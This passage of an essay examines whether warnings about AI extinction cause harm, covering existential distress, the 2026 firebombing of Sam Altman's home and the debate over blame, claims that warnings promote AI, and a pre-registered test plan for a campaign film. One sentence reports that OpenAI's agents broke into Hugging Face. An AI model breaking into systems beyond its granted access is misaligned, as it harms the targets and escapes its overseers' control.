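People who accept a warning but see no way to respond may give up. The signs would be lasting anxiety, abandoned plans, or less willingness to act among those who worry most. Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. That is consistent with his beliefs, but if Soares is wrong, a viewer who copied him could be poor in old age.

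Alkhalifah and colleagues asked 300 people in Saudi Arabia about existential anxiety and AI for a 2024 study, and more than nine in ten expressed a fear of death. A figure that high probably reflects the questions as much as it reflects AI. They also didn't test whether warnings had caused the fear.

Researchers have studied despair about climate change on a much larger scale. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 56 per cent agreed that humanity is doomed. More than 45 per cent said their feelings about the climate affected their daily lives. Charles Ogunbode and colleagues reported in 2022 that climate anxiety was correlated with worse mental wellbeing in 31 of the 32 countries they studied, but also with more environmental activism in 12 of them. Both studies are surveys, so they can't show whether anxiety made people act or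 whether activists worry more.

Distress alone doesn't make a warning a failure. A doctor who gives a patient bad news also causes distress, but hiding the diagnosis would usually be worse. The doctor also discusses treatment and checks on the patient afterwards. A film can at least suggest something useful to do, and its makers can ask a sample of viewers how they are a month later.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

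At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Police later arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters.

Federal prosecutors allege that a Texas man travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. They say he hit the glass doors of the company's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) reports that officers found kerosene, a lighter and a document called "Your Last Warning", which argued for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors and listed names and addresses.

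Fear of extinction appears in the material investigators have linked to him. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) reported that, according to court documents, he had written about "our impending extinction". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Substack account in his name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and that three days after the attack the FBI said it still had work to do on the Substack material (*Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, 2026).

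His lawyer instead blamed a mental health crisis in April and said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI, Newsday (2026) reported. According to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, she also said he had a history of autism and mental illness, and accused prosecutors of inflating a vandalism case. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and is presumed innocent. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

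If he wrote the documents, they are good evidence that he feared extinction from AI, but they don't prove that a book, film or forum caused the attack. A man with psychosis might have fixated on a different danger, but warnings about AI could also have given him a target and a sense of urgency.

He had some contact with two protest groups. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said he had posted 34 messages on its public Discord server over about two years and had no role in the organisation. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they thought was ambiguous. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, quoted a December 2025 message that it was "time to actually act". Stop AI, a separate group, said he had asked on its forum, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He stopped posting there when someone told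 him yes.

#### Who is to blame

Supporters of the AI industry quickly blamed the attack on people who warn about extinction. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, wrote that "doomers" should look at what they had "helped incite", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that some ideas "do have consequences", according to Fortune (2026). The investor Garry Tan went further in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, calling the attack the predictable endpoint of an ideology. He also described the suspect as a member of PauseAI, which the group denies.

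Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, makes a more careful argument. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. According to the NonZero Newsletter, she read the suspect's Discord posts and concluded that existential-risk rhetoric had shaped a long radicalisation.

Critics of OpenAI replied that Altman had used the same language. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quoted his 2015 description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". This shows that the industry helped spread the idea, but not whether spreading it is dangerous.

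Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that people should distinguish groups that want regulation or a pause from those that want to destroy technology. He also thinks ignoring public fears can itself cause resentment. PauseAI similarly argues that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. The suspect had only slight contact with two nonviolent groups. Neither had much chance to influence him, so that contact is weak evidence either way.

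A rough calculation counts against Tan's claim that the attack was predictable. In the October poll by ABC and its partners, a third of Americans called the risk of extinction high, which would be about 86 million adults. If the belief commonly led to violence, there would be far more than a handful of cases. But even a tiny rate matters with a mass audience. If a message led one person in 10 million to violence, a campaign that reached 30 million would produce three attackers.

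An earlier incident may be harder for the movement to dismiss. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a Stop AI co-founder had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. During an earlier internal dispute, according to Goldman, he had reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025.

Violence over AI could also come from opposition to data centres, not just fear of extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and he found a note opposing data centres under his doormat. Police had not announced a suspect or a motive. Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative counted at least six cases in the previous year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI policy or data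 centres.

Agustín Covarrubias helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk. He rejected blaming the safety community but told The Philadelphia Inquirer that preventing radicalisation has to be an "active, ongoing effort". For forum moderators, this could mean deciding in advance when to talk to someone privately and when to call the police. If they ban a worrying person, they can no longer notice whether that person is getting worse.

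### Whether warnings advertise AI

Some critics think warnings about extinction help AI companies even when the speaker opposes those companies. The linguist Emily Bender told KQED that saying a system could kill everyone is another way of saying it is very powerful. She and Hanna argue that optimists and pessimists both treat powerful AI as imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about the outcome. Gizmodo called AI executives' own warnings as much a sales tactic as an honest prediction.

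There is some evidence that warnings about AI can encourage people to build it. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building general AI, helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took the idea seriously, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI also contributed to OpenAI's founding.

But a few wealthy or ambitious people heard those early warnings when almost nobody else was interested in general AI. An ordinary YouTube viewer can't found a rival to OpenAI, and investors no longer need a film to learn that AI might be powerful. The danger is probably greater with officials, who could respond to a warning by trying to build the technology before another country does.

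Bender and Hanna also wrongly assume that everyone who fears extinction believes superintelligence is inevitable. ControlAI and PauseAI campaign because they think governments can stop it. Bender's other objection, that the technology doesn't do what its sellers claim, has become harder to defend since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Hanna also thinks the subject distracts politicians from existing harms, such as fake pornography and the use of automated systems to choose military targets. Her example is a 2023 Senate forum at which Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, asked participants for their probability of doom. But this was one of nine forums, and others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright, so it hardly crowded out other subjects.

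A campaign film has backfired if it makes viewers more eager for companies to build more powerful AI systems faster, even if it also makes them more afraid. The campaign can check for this by asking both viewers and a comparison group whether they want companies to do so.

### Tests to fix in advance

Suppose a group makes a film for Americans who are new to the subject of AI risk. The group wants viewers to understand why an AI system might escape human control, and it wants those viewers to write to Congress. Before releasing the film, the group publishes the tests it expects the film to pass.

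For most of them, the group recruits people online and randomly assigns each person to watch this film or an unrelated one of the same length. Everyone can stop watching at any time. Afterwards, each person gets a personal link to a tool for writing to Congress, so the group can count letters without relying on what people say they did.

| Test | Measure | Comparison | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
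| Views | Engaged views in the United States | The channel's last five films | 1 million, and above their average | 90 days after release |
| New audience | Viewers who had never watched AI-risk content | Viewers of the channel's last film | At least 50%, and a higher share than last time | 30 days after release |
| Understanding | People who can explain the danger in their own words | People shown the unrelated film | At least 15 points higher | 4 weeks after viewing |
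| Accuracy | People who wrongly believe that most experts expect extinction | People shown the unrelated film | At most 3 points higher | 4 weeks after viewing |
| Distress | Average score on GAD-7, a standard anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21 | People shown the unrelated film | At most 1 point higher | 4 weeks after viewing |
| Action | People who use their link to write to Congress | People shown the unrelated film | At least 1 point higher | 4 weeks after viewing |

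The action test needs the largest sample for its main threshold because few participants will write. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 0.2 to 1.2 per cent in the share who write, the group needs about 1,100 people in each half to finish the study. At $10 each, the 2,200 participants would cost $22,000, about 14 per cent of what 80,000 Hours spent on the *AI 2027* film.

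Now suppose that these are the results:

| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 1.3 million, against an average of 400,000 | Pass |
| New audience | 62%, against 45% for the last film | Pass |
| Understanding | 26%, against 22% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 1 point higher | Pass |
| Distress | 0.3 points higher | Pass |
| Action | 0.3%, against 0.2% | Fail |

The film attracted new people and did little harm, but it explained almost nothing and got hardly anyone to write a letter. If the group had counted only views, it would have called the film a success and asked donors to fund another. The 0.1 percentage point difference in letter-writing is too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. Even if it were real, and each view came from a different person, 1.3 million views would produce only about 1,300 extra letter-writers. The film cost $160,000 to make and $22,000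 to test, so each of them would have cost $140. If volunteers at street stalls could recruit letter-writers for $50 each, the group should fund stalls instead.

A group that wanted recruits might reach the opposite verdict on the same film. If 130 viewers took a course in AI safety and 20 were working in the field two years later, the film could be a bargain at about $9,000 per recruit. But the group would have to choose that purpose before the release, because almost any popular film will look like a success if the group picks a purpose to fit the results.

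Violence is too rare for a test like this to rule out. Even if none of a film's 10 million viewers attacked anyone, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10 million, by the statistical rule of three. A campaign can't wait for such evidence, so it should agree on its moderation rules and a contact for reporting threats before the film comes out.
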